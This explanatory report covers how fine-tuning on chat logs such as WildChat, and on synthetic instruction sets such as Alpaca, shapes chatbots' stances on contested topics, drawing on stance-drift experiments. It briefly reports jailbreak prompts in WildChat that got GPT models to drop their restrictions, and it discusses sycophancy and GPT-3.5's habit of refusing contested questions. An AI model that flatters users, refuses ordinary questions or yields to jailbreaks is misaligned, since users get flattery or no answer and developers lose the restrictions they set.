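# Values learned from real chat logs and from synthetic instruction data

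## What chat logs and synthetic instruction sets contain

A chatbot begins as a base language model, a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). Its developers then train it on example conversations so that it answers questions and carries out requests. These examples come largely from chat logs, which record real people talking to a chatbot already in use, and from synthetic instruction data, in which a model has written both the requests and the answers. A new model learns values from both kinds of data, as well as format and skills. An answer about immigration or abortion takes a position, even if that position is to favour no side, and a model trained on thousands of such answers tends to take the same position. The values it can learn depend on what the examples contain and which part of each example the training uses.

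### From base model to chatbot

A base model does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) illustrates this with Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta. Given "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base version outputs George W. Bush's name, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order, a treaty on plant varieties and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, outputs Bush's name and dates of office, then stops.

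That further training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce example replies to prompts. Preference optimization follows, using pairs of replies to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. It makes the preferred replies more likely and the rejected ones less likely. The common algorithms are PPO, which uses a separate model trained beforehand to score replies, and DPO and SimPO, which train on the pairs directly. Many recent recipes add a stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems.

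SFT works on pairs (x, y), where x is the prompt and y the reply. For a dataset D and a model with adjustable parameters θ, training lowers this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

The term inside the sum is the log of the probability that the model gives to token t of the reply, given the prompt and the reply's earlier tokens. A token with probability 0.5 adds about 0.69 to the loss, and one with probability 0.01 adds about 4.6, so training pushes the model hardest where the example reply differs most from what the model would have written.

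In SFT, developers normally mask the prompt, so its tokens serve as context and the loss is summed over the reply only. Pretraining uses the same formula but applies it to every token of the text. Lambert explains that in conversations with several turns, some developers count only the last reply and others count every reply, but both mask the user's messages.

If a user's message argues for closing the borders, training on that conversation makes the model more likely to answer similar messages as the recorded chatbot did, but does not directly make it more likely to produce the user's argument. The prompts still matter because they determine which topics the training covers and what sort of message each answer is attached to.

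A model might pick up values, stances or sycophancy from its training data. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) define a value as the underlying position behind a model's replies to questions that call for judgement as well as facts, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" rather than a request for the current immigration rate. A stance is the explicit position that one reply takes on a topic, which can be support, neutral or oppose. Since nobody can observe a value directly, they estimate it by averaging the probability of each stance over many questions on the topic, which gives the model's stance profile. Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering a user when the situation calls for correction or disagreement. Unlike a stance, it can't be identified from the reply alone, because the same supportive answer may be frank to one user and flattery to another.

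### Chat logs

Most of the research on inherited values draws on the chat log WildChat. To build it, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024, *WildChat*) offered the public free access to OpenAI's models in return for the right to publish the conversations. From April 2023 to May 2024 they ran two chatbots, one on GPT-3.5-Turbo and the other on GPT-4, on Hugging Face Spaces, a site that hosts AI demonstrations. Visitors needed no account, but before chatting they had to accept a statement about the collection, use and sharing of their data, and then confirm in a second window that it could be published.

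One prompt that Zhao and colleagues reproduce is "Was Putin right to invade Ukraine?" The user typed it into the chat window, the service passed it to OpenAI, and a GPT model answered. The service stored the exchange as one turn. The researchers then joined turns into conversations by matching the message history, IP address and technical details of the browser. They also removed names, phone numbers and similar details and replaced the IP address with a scrambled code. Anyone who fine-tunes a model on this record uses the user's question as x and the GPT model's answer as y, so the position on Ukraine in the training data comes from the OpenAI model.

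The published set holds 1,039,785 conversations from about 205,000 IP addresses. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered in roughly 76 percent of them and GPT-4 in the rest. About 53 percent of the turns are in English. In a sample of 1,000 conversations, an automatic classifier put 62 percent of opening English prompts under writing help or creative writing and 7 percent under coding. The prompts are often vague or careless (one complete prompt is "buying a car from a junkyard that hasnt ran since 1975"), they switch subject halfway, and a considerable share concern politics. The users are self-selected, and many of them probably work in IT.

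Users can also influence a chatbot's replies. Zhao and colleagues traced seven "jailbreaks" in WildChat, which are prompts shared online to get a chatbot to ignore its restrictions. The most frequent appears 3,903 times, from 211 users, and automatic filters flagged the chatbot's answer as toxic in 62 percent of those cases. So although a GPT model wrote every reply in WildChat, some replies show how it behaved under pressure from a small number of persistent users rather than how it behaves by default.

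*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains a million conversations collected between April and August 2023 from a free website where visitors could talk to any of 25 models or compare two side by side. Visitors gave consent through the site's terms of use. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, point out that people came to this site mainly to test models, whereas WildChat's users mostly had a task of their own. The LMSYS prompts are therefore shorter and include more edge cases and ill-defined requests.

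The site's default model was Vicuna, and its 13-billion-parameter version alone accounts for 490,712 of the conversations. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) describes fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA on about 70,000 conversations from ShareGPT, a website where people posted their exchanges with ChatGPT, with the loss computed only on the chatbot's side. About half of LMSYS-Chat-1M therefore contains answers from a model trained to imitate ChatGPT, using conversations that users thought worth showing to others.

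Zheng and colleagues tested whether a fine-tuned model's performance depends on which models wrote the replies in its training data. They fine-tuned the same 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model separately on two subsets: 45,000 conversations with models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and 39,000 conversations with open models in which users had voted for the reply. The model trained on the first subset scored 6.03 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of chat quality, and the other scored 5.86. On MMLU, a test of knowledge, they scored 47.7 and 45.0. The comparison is rough because the subsets also differ in their prompts and the first has nearly twice as many tokens. They nevertheless concluded that the open models' answers were the weak part of the data. They considered the prompts themselves valuable and suggested that others could have better models answer them.

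### Instructions written by a model

Before large public chat logs existed, researchers cut costs by having a model write the users' instructions as well as the responses. For *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) wrote 175 seed tasks with help from their labmates, each an instruction with one worked example. GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest base model, generated everything else in a loop.

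In each round, their program drew eight instructions from the pool, six written by people and two by the model, and gave them to GPT-3 as a list to continue. One of the resulting instructions was "Classify whether this tweet contains political content or not." GPT-3 then judged whether each new instruction was a classification task, meaning one with a small set of possible answers, using 31 seed instructions as a guide. For other tasks, GPT-3 wrote an input first and then the answer. For classification tasks, this order produced lopsided data. When the task was to detect grammar errors, for example, GPT-3 mostly wrote correct sentences. The program therefore had it write the possible labels first and then an input to fit each one. For the tweet task, GPT-3 would write a label such as "political" and then a tweet to match.

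In the last step, the program rejected any instruction whose wording overlapped too closely with one already in the pool, as measured by a ROUGE-L score of 0.7 or more. It also rejected requests about images or graphs and malformed examples. The rest went into the pool, where later rounds could draw on them. The final set had 52,445 instructions with 82,439 worked examples. One author checked 200 of them by hand and judged that 92 percent of the instructions described a valid task but only 58 percent of the answers were correct and acceptable. The team then fine-tuned GPT-3 on this material, computing the loss only on the answers and not on the prompts. GPT-3 was thus both the teacher, which writes the replies, and the student, which learns from them.

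*Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) used one model to write the training data and another to learn from it. The teacher was text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model that had already learned to follow instructions. Starting from the same 175 seeds, it wrote 52,000 new instructions and an answer to each, for less than $500. The student was the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, whose training took three hours and cost less than $100. In a blind comparison by five of the authors, the student's answers won 90 times and the teacher's 89 times. Taori and colleagues also noticed that Alpaca's answers were typically shorter than ChatGPT's, and traced this to the short answers of text-davinci-003. Brevity is harmless, but the student learned it from the teacher's answers without anyone having asked for it.

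The weakness of the recipe is that 175 seeds written in one laboratory influence all the instructions generated later. A later method replaces the seeds with personas, which are short descriptions of imaginary people. A program takes personas from a large collection and has a model write a request that each person might make, so the variety comes from the personas rather than from a growing pool of earlier instructions. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, applies this method to requests with exact, checkable constraints. The developers generated persona-based prompts, had the model QwQ-32B answer them, ran a checking program for each constraint and kept only the answers that passed. This produced more than 220,000 examples in the training set of the 7-billion-parameter model. The programs check only whether an answer obeys the constraint,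 not any opinion it may express.

### Who wrote the prompt and who wrote the reply

People can also write both sides. In OpenAssistant, a project of some 13,500 volunteers, contributors wrote the user's messages and the assistant's alike. The set contains 161,443 messages, according to *A Survey of LLM Prompt Datasets* (2025). No Robots, with about 10,000 examples, is another human-written set. Sorting the data by author gives four cases:

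| | A person wrote the reply | A model wrote the reply |
|---|---|---|
| **A person wrote the prompt** | OpenAssistant, No Robots | WildChat, LMSYS-Chat-1M and ShareGPT, with the reply the user received; also WildChat or LMSYS prompts with a newer model's reply |
| **A model wrote the prompt** | None of the sets described here | Self-Instruct, Alpaca, persona-based data |

When a dataset is described as containing real conversations, "real" refers to the prompts. In both WildChat and Alpaca, OpenAI models wrote the responses that a student model learns from. Only datasets with human-written responses provide direct evidence of how people themselves answer contested questions, and those datasets are small.

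The upper right cell contains two different kinds of data. Liu and colleagues took prompts from the logs and had a stronger model write new answers. For randomly chosen LMSYS prompts, an automatic scoring model scored the new answer higher than the logged one in 88 percent of cases. Regeneration keeps the user's words but discards the original teacher model's answers, along with whatever outlook they carried.

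Authorship is not the only difference between the sets. Zhao and colleagues measured several of them side by side, with lengths in tokens and a moderation tool from OpenAI to flag unsafe messages:

| Dataset | Conversations | Average turns | Average prompt length | Average reply length | User turns flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 52,002 | 1.0 | 20 | 65 | 0.01% |
| OpenAssistant | 46,283 | 2.3 | 33 | 212 | 0.53% |
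| ShareGPT | 94,145 | 3.5 | 94 | 348 | 0.16% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 1,000,000 | 2.0 | 70 | 216 | 3.08% |
| WildChat | 1,039,785 | 2.5 | 296 | 441 | 6.05% |

Alpaca's synthetic users each send one short, polite request. They never reply to object, insist or say thanks, so a model trained on Alpaca gets no examples of how an assistant should respond to pushback. WildChat's users write longer messages, send more than one in about 41 percent of conversations, and make requests that never appear in Alpaca. WildChat's replies are also nearly seven times as long as Alpaca's, and because the training loss is summed over reply tokens, one WildChat turn gives the model correspondingly more to imitate.

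Bhatia and colleagues selected WildChat and Alpaca for their experiments because both are widely used and their contents differ sharply. The two sets differ in topics, users, teacher and answer length all at once, so a difference in stances between students trained on them could come from any of these.

### What recent open models train on

Leading companies seldom publish their fine-tuning data, so the evidence on current practice comes from fully open models. Lambert recalls that small human-written sets such as No Robots gave the best results soon after ChatGPT's release, and reports that large synthetic sets now work best for most tasks. One such model, Olmo 3, uses nearly every kind of data described above. It comes in a Think version, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, and an Instruct version, which answers directly.

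The SFT set for the 7-billion-parameter Think model has about 2.27 million examples. Mathematics, science and code make up about 72 percent of them. Persona-based prompts account for 10 percent, WildChat prompts for under 4 percent and OpenAssistant prompts for 0.3 percent. Alpaca does not appear. The developers discarded the original GPT replies to the WildChat prompts and had DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, write new ones. WildChat makes up a larger share of the Instruct version, with 302,406 of about 2.1 million examples, according to the breakdown reproduced in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026).

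An experiment by the Olmo developers suggests why they use both real and synthetic prompts. They fine-tuned a test model on 100,000 reasoning examples, then repeated the run, each time adding up to 100,000 examples of one other kind. Adding WildChat and OpenAssistant prompts raised the score on AlpacaEval, an automatic test of chat quality, from 19.0 to 38.5, while persona-based prompts raised it to 34.2. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows exact constraints, the persona-based data raised the score from 35.7 to 70.4, and the WildChat and OpenAssistant prompts raised it to 48.8. The developers chose their mixture using benchmarks like these, none of which measures stances.

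The 2026 models follow the same pattern. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) reuses Olmo 3's Instruct data unchanged. For its reasoning version, it adds only function-calling examples to Olmo 3's SFT data. These examples show the model using outside tools, and were built from Instruct prompts with newly supplied reasoning text. *Puro-2B* (2026), a report on a small model built on a budget of about $5,000, includes a fine-tuning run on a blend of WildChat, No Robots, OpenAssistant, persona-based data and about a dozen other sources. WildChat also serves as a record of human behaviour. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) used some 140,000 of its sessions to study how people settle into habits of prompting.

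Training a model only on WildChat, with its original GPT replies, or only on Alpaca isolates the effect of one dataset. The results do not carry over directly to a product trained on a blend of twenty sources, but the concern about learned values still applies. When the Olmo 3 developers cleaned the new replies from DeepSeek R1 and QwQ-32B, both models from Chinese companies, they removed examples that mentioned other AI developers and examples whose reasoning reflected Chinese political values.

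## Stances learned from WildChat and from Alpaca

To see how much a model absorbs the outlook of its training data, Bhatia and colleagues trained copies of the same base model on either WildChat or Alpaca, then asked every copy the same contested questions. The WildChat models mostly avoided taking sides, while the Alpaca models still took sides and, on most topics, favoured the topic in question somewhat more often than before the training. The difference was large and appeared early in training. Its cause is harder to identify because the datasets differ in far more than who wrote the prompts.

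### How the experiment worked

Bhatia and colleagues started with four base models: Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and Alibaba's Qwen 3 with 4 and 8 billion. They fine-tuned each one separately on the English part of WildChat and on Alpaca. Setting aside a tenth of each dataset for validation left 255,751 training examples in WildChat and 46,801 in Alpaca. They trained each model for three passes through the data in batches of 128 examples, or about 6,000 steps for WildChat and 1,100 for Alpaca. They saved and tested a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, every 500 steps for WildChat and every 100 for Alpaca.

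Both versions of each model started from the same base model, so any difference between them comes from fine-tuning, not pretraining. Standard tests of knowledge and reasoning also showed no loss of ability, so the changes in stance are not a side effect of a damaged model.

The questions come from PRISM, a collection of 8,100 prompts on value-related subjects written by people in 75 countries. Many were statements, such as "I think that abortion should be completely legal and free under any circumstances". Bhatia and colleagues used GPT-4o to turn these statements into questions, so this one now begins "Do you think". The rewording removed the asker's stated opinion, which affects what the results can show about sycophancy.

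An algorithm then grouped the questions by meaning into 22 clusters. The researchers kept the 11 clusters on topics where people's values clearly differ. They had GPT-4o discard any question that did not raise a value-based issue with several perspectives, then drew 50 questions at random from each remaining cluster. The resulting 550 questions cover abortion, immigration, climate change, the death penalty, race, gender and LGBTQ+ identity, religion, family, work, elections, and economic and social policy.

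The researchers sampled five replies to every question from each checkpoint, because a model can take different positions on different attempts. Each reply was limited to 256 tokens. They then gave GPT-4o the question, the reply and the name of the topic, and asked it to choose between support, neutral and oppose. They told it to count as neutral any reply that neither supports nor opposes the topic, or that avoids expressing a stance. They recorded the probability GPT-4o gave to each option, so a borderline reply could count as 0.6 support and 0.4 neutral.

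Two of the authors checked this classifier on 100 replies and agreed with it on 92 percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, also classified 25,000 replies. Its labels matched GPT-4o's on 93.4 percent of them, and the two models' probabilities had a correlation of 0.89. A quirk of GPT-4o is therefore unlikely to explain the results. The checks are weaker evidence that support, neutral and oppose are sensible categories for all 11 topics, because both authors and both models used the same three.

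### Stance profile, drift magnitude and drift time

As a formula, the stance profile of a model θ on a topic T is:

$$v_\theta(T) = \mathbb{E}_{x \in X_T,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\,p(s \mid x, y, T)\,\big]_{s \in \{\text{support, neutral, oppose}\}}$$

Here X_T is the set of questions on topic T, y is a reply sampled from the model, and p(s | x, y, T) is the probability the classifier assigns to stance s.

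As an invented example, suppose a topic has only two questions. Each of the first two rows below is the average over the replies to one question, and the average of those two rows is the base model's profile. The last row is the same model's profile after fine-tuning.

| Invented example | Support | Neutral | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, question 1 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Base model, question 2 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
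| Base model, profile | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Fine-tuned model, profile | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 |

Drift magnitude is the change in one stance between two checkpoints t and t′, here the start and end of SFT:

$$M_{s}(t, t') = v_{\theta,t'}(T)_s - v_{\theta,t}(T)_s$$

In the example, the change is −0.20 for support, +0.35 for neutral and −0.15 for oppose. The three probabilities add up to one, so the changes add up to zero, apart from rounding, and a rise in neutral means a fall in support, oppose or both.

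Drift time measures how quickly a stance shifts, as the fraction of training steps it needs to come within the 95 percent confidence interval of its highest or lowest value during the run. Suppose the invented run lasts 1,000 steps. Neutral is at 0.55 after 100 steps and 0.72 after 200, peaks at 0.75 after 800, and ends at 0.70. If the confidence interval around the peak runs from 0.70 to 0.80, neutral first enters it at step 200, so the drift time is 200/1,000, or 0.2. Even a stance that hardly moves has a drift time, so the number means little without the magnitude.

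### What each dataset did to the models

On immigration, WildChat raised the neutral share of Llama-3-3B by 0.38 and lowered support by 0.12 and opposition by 0.26. Alpaca barely changed the neutral share (+0.01), but raised support by 0.15 and lowered opposition by the same amount. These changes leave the WildChat model 0.37 more neutral than the Alpaca model, 0.27 less supportive of immigration and 0.11 less opposed. The WildChat model's lower support therefore reflects more neutrality rather than more opposition.

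The researchers asked Qwen-3-4B, for example, whether to close the gates and stop immigration. The base model answered no and listed what immigrants contribute. After training on WildChat, the model began its reply with "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions or beliefs" and gave arguments on both sides. After training on Alpaca, it answered no, as the base model had. That reply was three sentences long and included "Immigration brings diversity and enriches our culture."

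In Llama-3-3B, the shift towards neutral on immigration had a drift time of 0.09. The published drift times rise in steps of about 0.09, which matches the spacing of the checkpoints, so the shift may have been complete before the researchers could first detect it. By that checkpoint, the model had been trained on about 64,000 conversations (500 steps of 128 examples).

The first version of the paper, from October 2025, gives results for every topic, which the revised 2026 text leaves out. For Llama-3-3B they are:

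| Topic | WildChat: support | WildChat: neutral | Alpaca: support | Alpaca: neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | −0.30 | +0.73 | +0.15 | +0.10 |
| Economic and social policy | −0.38 | +0.66 | +0.03 | +0.14 |
| Elections and politics | −0.29 | +0.59 | +0.03 | +0.07 |
| Death penalty | −0.17 | +0.48 | −0.07 | +0.04 |
| Religion and spirituality | −0.28 | +0.46 | +0.09 | −0.03 |
| Immigration | −0.12 | +0.38 | +0.15 | +0.01 |
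| Gender and LGBTQ+ identity | −0.02 | +0.30 | +0.23 | 0.00 |
| Family and relationships | −0.18 | +0.29 | 0.00 | +0.02 |
| Climate change | −0.03 | +0.25 | +0.10 | 0.00 |
| Work | −0.05 | +0.19 | +0.06 | +0.04 |
| Race and racism | −0.03 | +0.14 | +0.13 | −0.12 |

Training on WildChat made the model more neutral on every topic, but by very different amounts. The shift was largest on abortion, economic policy and elections, where a company has obvious reasons to keep its chatbot neutral. On climate change and gender, the added neutral replies almost all replaced replies that had opposed climate action or gender equality, while the share of supportive replies barely fell.

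One of the sample replies fits this pattern. Asked whether schools may teach children about different gender identities, Llama-3-8B trained on WildChat first says it has no personal opinion, but then argues that such teaching promotes inclusivity and that schools have a responsibility to provide it.

Averaging the same figures over all 11 topics allows a comparison across the four base models:

| Base model | WildChat: support | WildChat: neutral | Alpaca: support | Alpaca: neutral |
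|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-3B | −0.17 | +0.41 | +0.08 | +0.02 |
| Llama-3-8B | −0.19 | +0.41 | +0.08 | +0.03 |
| Qwen-3-4B | −0.18 | +0.34 | +0.07 | +0.02 |
| Qwen-3-8B | −0.20 | +0.30 | +0.03 | −0.02 |

WildChat consistently raised neutral stances, on all 11 topics in all four models. Alpaca's effect is much weaker and depends on the base model. In Qwen-3-8B, support rose on six topics and fell on five. Even on immigration, the paper's main example, Alpaca raised support in Qwen-3-4B by only 0.01. Most of the contrast between the two datasets therefore comes from WildChat's large shift toward neutral stances.

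The two Llama rows may also be weaker evidence than two independent results. The tables for the 3-billion and 8-billion-parameter models list the same drift times in many rows, and no drift magnitude differs by more than 0.07. Separate training runs would not normally agree so closely.

Bhatia and colleagues conclude that SFT largely sets a model's values, because later preference optimization on popular preference datasets changed those values little. The LessWrong post *where do llm values come from* reports a larger role for preference optimization. In the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct model, values changed most during both SFT and DPO.

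### The stances in the data

If the models learned their stances by imitation, the same stances should appear in the training examples. To check, Bhatia and colleagues searched each dataset for examples close in meaning to one of the 550 test questions. They converted the texts to vectors and kept every example with a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 to a question (1 means the vectors point in the same direction). They then classified these examples the same way they had classified the models' replies.

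In the sampled data, 72.3 percent of the WildChat examples were neutral and 67 percent of the Alpaca examples were supportive. Models trained on each dataset shifted toward its most common stance, as one would expect if they learned stances from the replies they were trained to reproduce.

The 72.3 percent neutral share combines refusals to give a view with balanced discussions and does not show how many there are of each. A reader who wants to think through the death penalty would get much more from a balanced discussion than from a refusal. A developer who chose WildChat to get an even-handed model might also be teaching it not to answer.

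Refusals may help explain why the shift toward neutrality was so fast. A sentence such as "As an AI language model, I don't have personal opinions" fits any contested question, so a model needs to learn it only once to become more neutral on all 11 topics. By contrast, learning a balanced case for and against abortion does not help a model answer a question about labour law. Bhatia and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it is consistent with their finding that the shift was already near its peak on every topic at the first checkpoint.

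The models trained on Alpaca match their data less closely. Two-thirds of Alpaca's relevant examples are supportive, yet support rose by only 0.03 to 0.08 on average. The base models may already have given supportive answers much of the time, as Qwen-3-4B did on immigration, so more supportive examples would have taught them little. Or Alpaca, which consists mainly of everyday tasks, may contain too few examples on contested topics to have much effect. The two percentages give only the mix of stances among the relevant examples, so they don't show how many such examples there are.

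The label can also mislead when the user has asked for a one-sided text. If an instruction calls for an essay in favour of renewable energy, a good answer supports climate action, whatever the teacher's own opinion. Such instructions could raise the share of supportive responses in Alpaca without reflecting the views of its teacher, text-davinci-003. A student trained on these responses might learn to write persuasive essays on request without learning to favour climate action.

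### Support for a topic is not agreement with the user

Bhatia and colleagues connect Alpaca's supportive replies with earlier findings that synthetic instruction data often makes models "overly agreeable or supportive". That phrase covers both agreeing with the person asking and supporting the topic, but the classifier measured only support for the topic.

If a user asks "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" and the model answers "No", the classifier would label the reply as support because it favours immigration. But if the question reflects the user's own view, the model has disagreed with the user. The Alpaca version of Qwen-3-4B gave this kind of answer.

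A model that says yes to everything would have a profile that reflects only the wording of the questions. If 30 of the 50 immigration questions proposed restrictions and 20 proposed openness, its profile would be 0.6 oppose and 0.4 support. A model with a moderate dislike of immigration could have the same profile, and the average over a topic can't distinguish the two. Rewording PRISM's statements as questions had also already removed many of the opinions that a sycophantic model might have agreed with.

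Pairs of prompts framed to draw out opposite stances can distinguish a model with a settled view from one that tends to agree, because the agreeable model would contradict itself. *VAL-Bench* (2025) has 115,000 such pairs on controversial issues from Wikipedia. It uses a language model, which the researchers checked against human annotators, to judge whether the two replies keep to one position or both stay neutral. Bhatia and colleagues did not use such pairs, so their results don't show whether Alpaca made the models more agreeable.

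"Support" does not have a consistent political direction. In American politics, support for abortion, immigration and climate action is usually a liberal position, while support for the death penalty is usually a conservative one. The classifier's topic for economic questions was "progressive economic and social policies", so support on that topic meant support for progressive policies. The topic for family questions was "family and relationship values", which both liberals and conservatives would say they support. An average of 67 percent support across these topics is therefore weak evidence of political leaning.

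Support for the death penalty fell in all four models trained on Alpaca, by between 0.03 and 0.08, while support for abortion and for gender equality and LGBTQ+ rights rose in all four. This looks more like a liberal lean than a general tendency to favour whatever topic came up, which should have raised support for the death penalty too. But the changes on the death penalty are small, and economic policy does not fit the pattern, since support for progressive policies stayed level in Qwen-3-4B and fell by 0.06 in Qwen-3-8B.

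Race is the hardest topic to interpret. The classifier's topic was "racism", and Alpaca raised support for it by 0.13 in three of the models and 0.06 in the fourth. It seems more likely that the classifier sometimes counted answers such as "yes, racism is still a serious problem" as support than that the models became more favourable to racism, but the published averages aren't enough to tell. Anyone using these figures to choose training data would need to read the replies.

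### What else differs between the two datasets

Bhatia and colleagues compared only one chat log with one synthetic set, so their experiment does not show that data from real users makes models neutral and synthetic data makes them opinionated. Other differences between the two datasets could produce the same result.

The most important difference between the datasets is which models wrote the replies. GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 wrote those in WildChat, while text-davinci-003 wrote those in Alpaca. Bhatia and colleagues suggest that WildChat makes models neutral because GPT-3.5 tended to refuse, although the source they cite is a post about excessive refusals on OpenAI's community forum. Other researchers who trained models on these datasets had also expected them to resemble the models that wrote the replies. Taori and colleagues described Alpaca's behaviour as similar in quality to that of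 text-davinci-003. The Allen Institute for AI warns that WildLlama, a model fine-tuned on WildChat, may have inherited the biases of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

If the teacher model explains the result, then the neutral stances reflect how OpenAI had trained its chatbots by 2023 and have little to do with WildChat's users. A synthetic dataset written by GPT-3.5 might have produced equally neutral models, and text-davinci-003 might have given opinionated answers to WildChat's prompts. Testing this requires keeping the prompts fixed and changing only the replies.

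WildChat also supplied more than five times as many training examples as Alpaca, but the number of examples alone can't explain why its models became more neutral. They were already about as neutral as they would ever become after 64,000 examples, whereas an Alpaca model processed about 140,000 over its three passes and ended up hardly more neutral than it began. The amount of text might still explain the difference. WildChat's replies average 441 tokens and Alpaca's 65, so even those first 64,000 conversations contained far more text to imitate than the whole Alpaca run.

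Length could also affect stance directly. A reply of 65 tokens, roughly two or three sentences, has room for a position and a reason, but hardly enough for two sides of the abortion debate. A teacher may therefore seem opinionated only because it writes briefly, and its students would learn both the brevity and the one-sidedness. The test may also have widened the gap a little by cutting replies off at 256 tokens. WildChat models are more likely to write long answers that reach a conclusion only at the end, and the cutoff could have removed the part that took a side.

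The conversations also differ in form. WildChat's users can push back, and they bring up politics on their own, which gives the model many direct examples of how to handle it. Alpaca's instructions are mostly isolated tasks. A chat log may therefore teach a model more about contested questions because it contains more of them, whichever way the replies lean. Using real users' prompts would then strengthen the teacher model's influence without determining its direction.

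Despite these uncertainties, the experiment shows that developers who chose either dataset to make a model follow instructions would also have influenced how it talks about abortion and elections. With WildChat, the effect was large, quick and consistent across four base models. But that result is for WildChat with its original replies. There is no particular reason to expect a model trained on the Olmo 3 version, which has new replies from DeepSeek R1, to become neutral in the way that GPT-3.5 was.

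## Whether values come from the prompts or the replies

In three main studies, researchers kept the prompts fixed and varied only the teacher, which a comparison of WildChat with Alpaca can't do. In all three, the student's behaviour changed with the teacher. Style and some quite specific habits passed from teacher to student, but benchmark skills and social bias did so unreliably. One trait seemed to depend on the prompts instead. None of the studies measured political stances, so they provide only indirect evidence about stances.

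### How the prompts and the teacher combine

Suppose a teacher T answers prompts drawn from a distribution P. The expected share of replies that take stance s is:

$$q(s) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\big[p_T(s \mid x)\big] = \sum_k w_k\, p_T(s \mid k)$$

Here p_T(s | x) is the probability that the teacher's reply to prompt x takes stance s. The second form groups the prompts into types. The weight w_k is the share of prompts of type k, and p_T(s | k) is the average of p_T(s | x) over prompts of that type. The choice of prompts sets the weights, and the choice of teacher sets the probabilities.

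Suppose every prompt about immigration is either an open question ("Should we let in more migrants?") or a request for a one-sided text ("Write a speech in favour of immigration"). An opinionated teacher usually takes a side on the open questions and a cautious one avoids doing so, but both will normally write the speech.

| Invented teacher | Type of prompt | Support | Neutral | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
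| Cautious | Open question | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| Cautious | Speech request | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Opinionated | Open question | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Opinionated | Speech request | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.00 |

Now suppose one set of prompts is 80 percent open questions and another is 80 percent speech requests. With the cautious teacher, the neutral share of the question-heavy set is 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.72. The same calculation gives the other figures:

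| Prompts | Teacher | Support | Neutral | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly questions | Cautious | 0.24 | 0.72 | 0.04 |
| Mostly questions | Opinionated | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Mostly speeches | Cautious | 0.66 | 0.33 | 0.01 |
| Mostly speeches | Opinionated | 0.88 | 0.09 | 0.03 |

The data in the top row is 72 percent neutral. Changing only the teacher makes it 67 percent supportive, and changing only the prompts makes it 66 percent. Either change alone can therefore produce a contrast like the one Bhatia and colleagues found between WildChat's examples and Alpaca's.

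Two datasets with the same overall support can produce different students, because SFT trains the student to match the teacher's reply to each prompt, not the average of the dataset. A student that imitated the cautious teacher perfectly would write speeches on request and stay neutral on open questions, whichever set of prompts it had trained on. Real students imitate imperfectly and generalise from the prompts in their training data. If only one prompt in five is an open question, the student sees few examples of the teacher's neutrality, and it may answer open questions as its base model did or as one-sidedly as it writes speeches.

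### Style and skill

*WILDCHAT-50M* (Feuer and Hegde, 2025) is the largest collection of alternative replies. Feuer and Hegde kept the users' messages from WildChat and had more than 50 open models, with 0.5 to 104 billion parameters, write new answers. Each model generated replies for over a million conversations. The prompts are not perfectly neutral between these teacher models, because a user's second message was a reaction to the original GPT answer rather than the new model's.

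Feuer and Hegde then fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on 250,000 conversations from each of six teachers. The AlpacaEval scores below are length-adjusted win rates, as judged by GPT-4o-mini. MMLU Pro tests knowledge.

| Teacher | Student's AlpacaEval | Student's MT-Bench | Student's MMLU Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 41.00 | 6.86 | 0.30 |
| Jamba 1.5 Mini | 25.14 | 6.05 | 0.29 |
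| Llama 3.3 70B | 24.91 | 6.23 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.12 | 6.26 | 0.33 |
| Qwen2 7B | 17.26 | 6.03 | 0.30 |
| Command R+ | 13.44 | 6.05 | 0.32 |

With the same base model and the same source of prompts, the model trained on the best teacher's replies had a chat score three times as high as the model trained on the worst teacher's. The teacher's size does not explain the ranking, because Command R+ is the largest of the six at 104 billion parameters. Knowledge scores varied much less.

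To test whether students inherit their teachers' style, Feuer and Hegde counted formatting features, such as bold text, lists and headings, in 80 replies from each of two teachers and their students. The Qwen teacher used bold 741 times and its student 808 times, while the Llama teacher used it 406 times and its student 331 times. Averaged over ten features, the ratio of student to teacher was 0.91 in one pair and 1.05 in the other, where 1 would be a perfect match. The average ratio between the two students was 2.61. That figure is inflated by one rare kind of heading, which the Qwen student used 33 times and the Llama student three times, but the counts for bold text also show that each student was closer to its teacher than to the other student.

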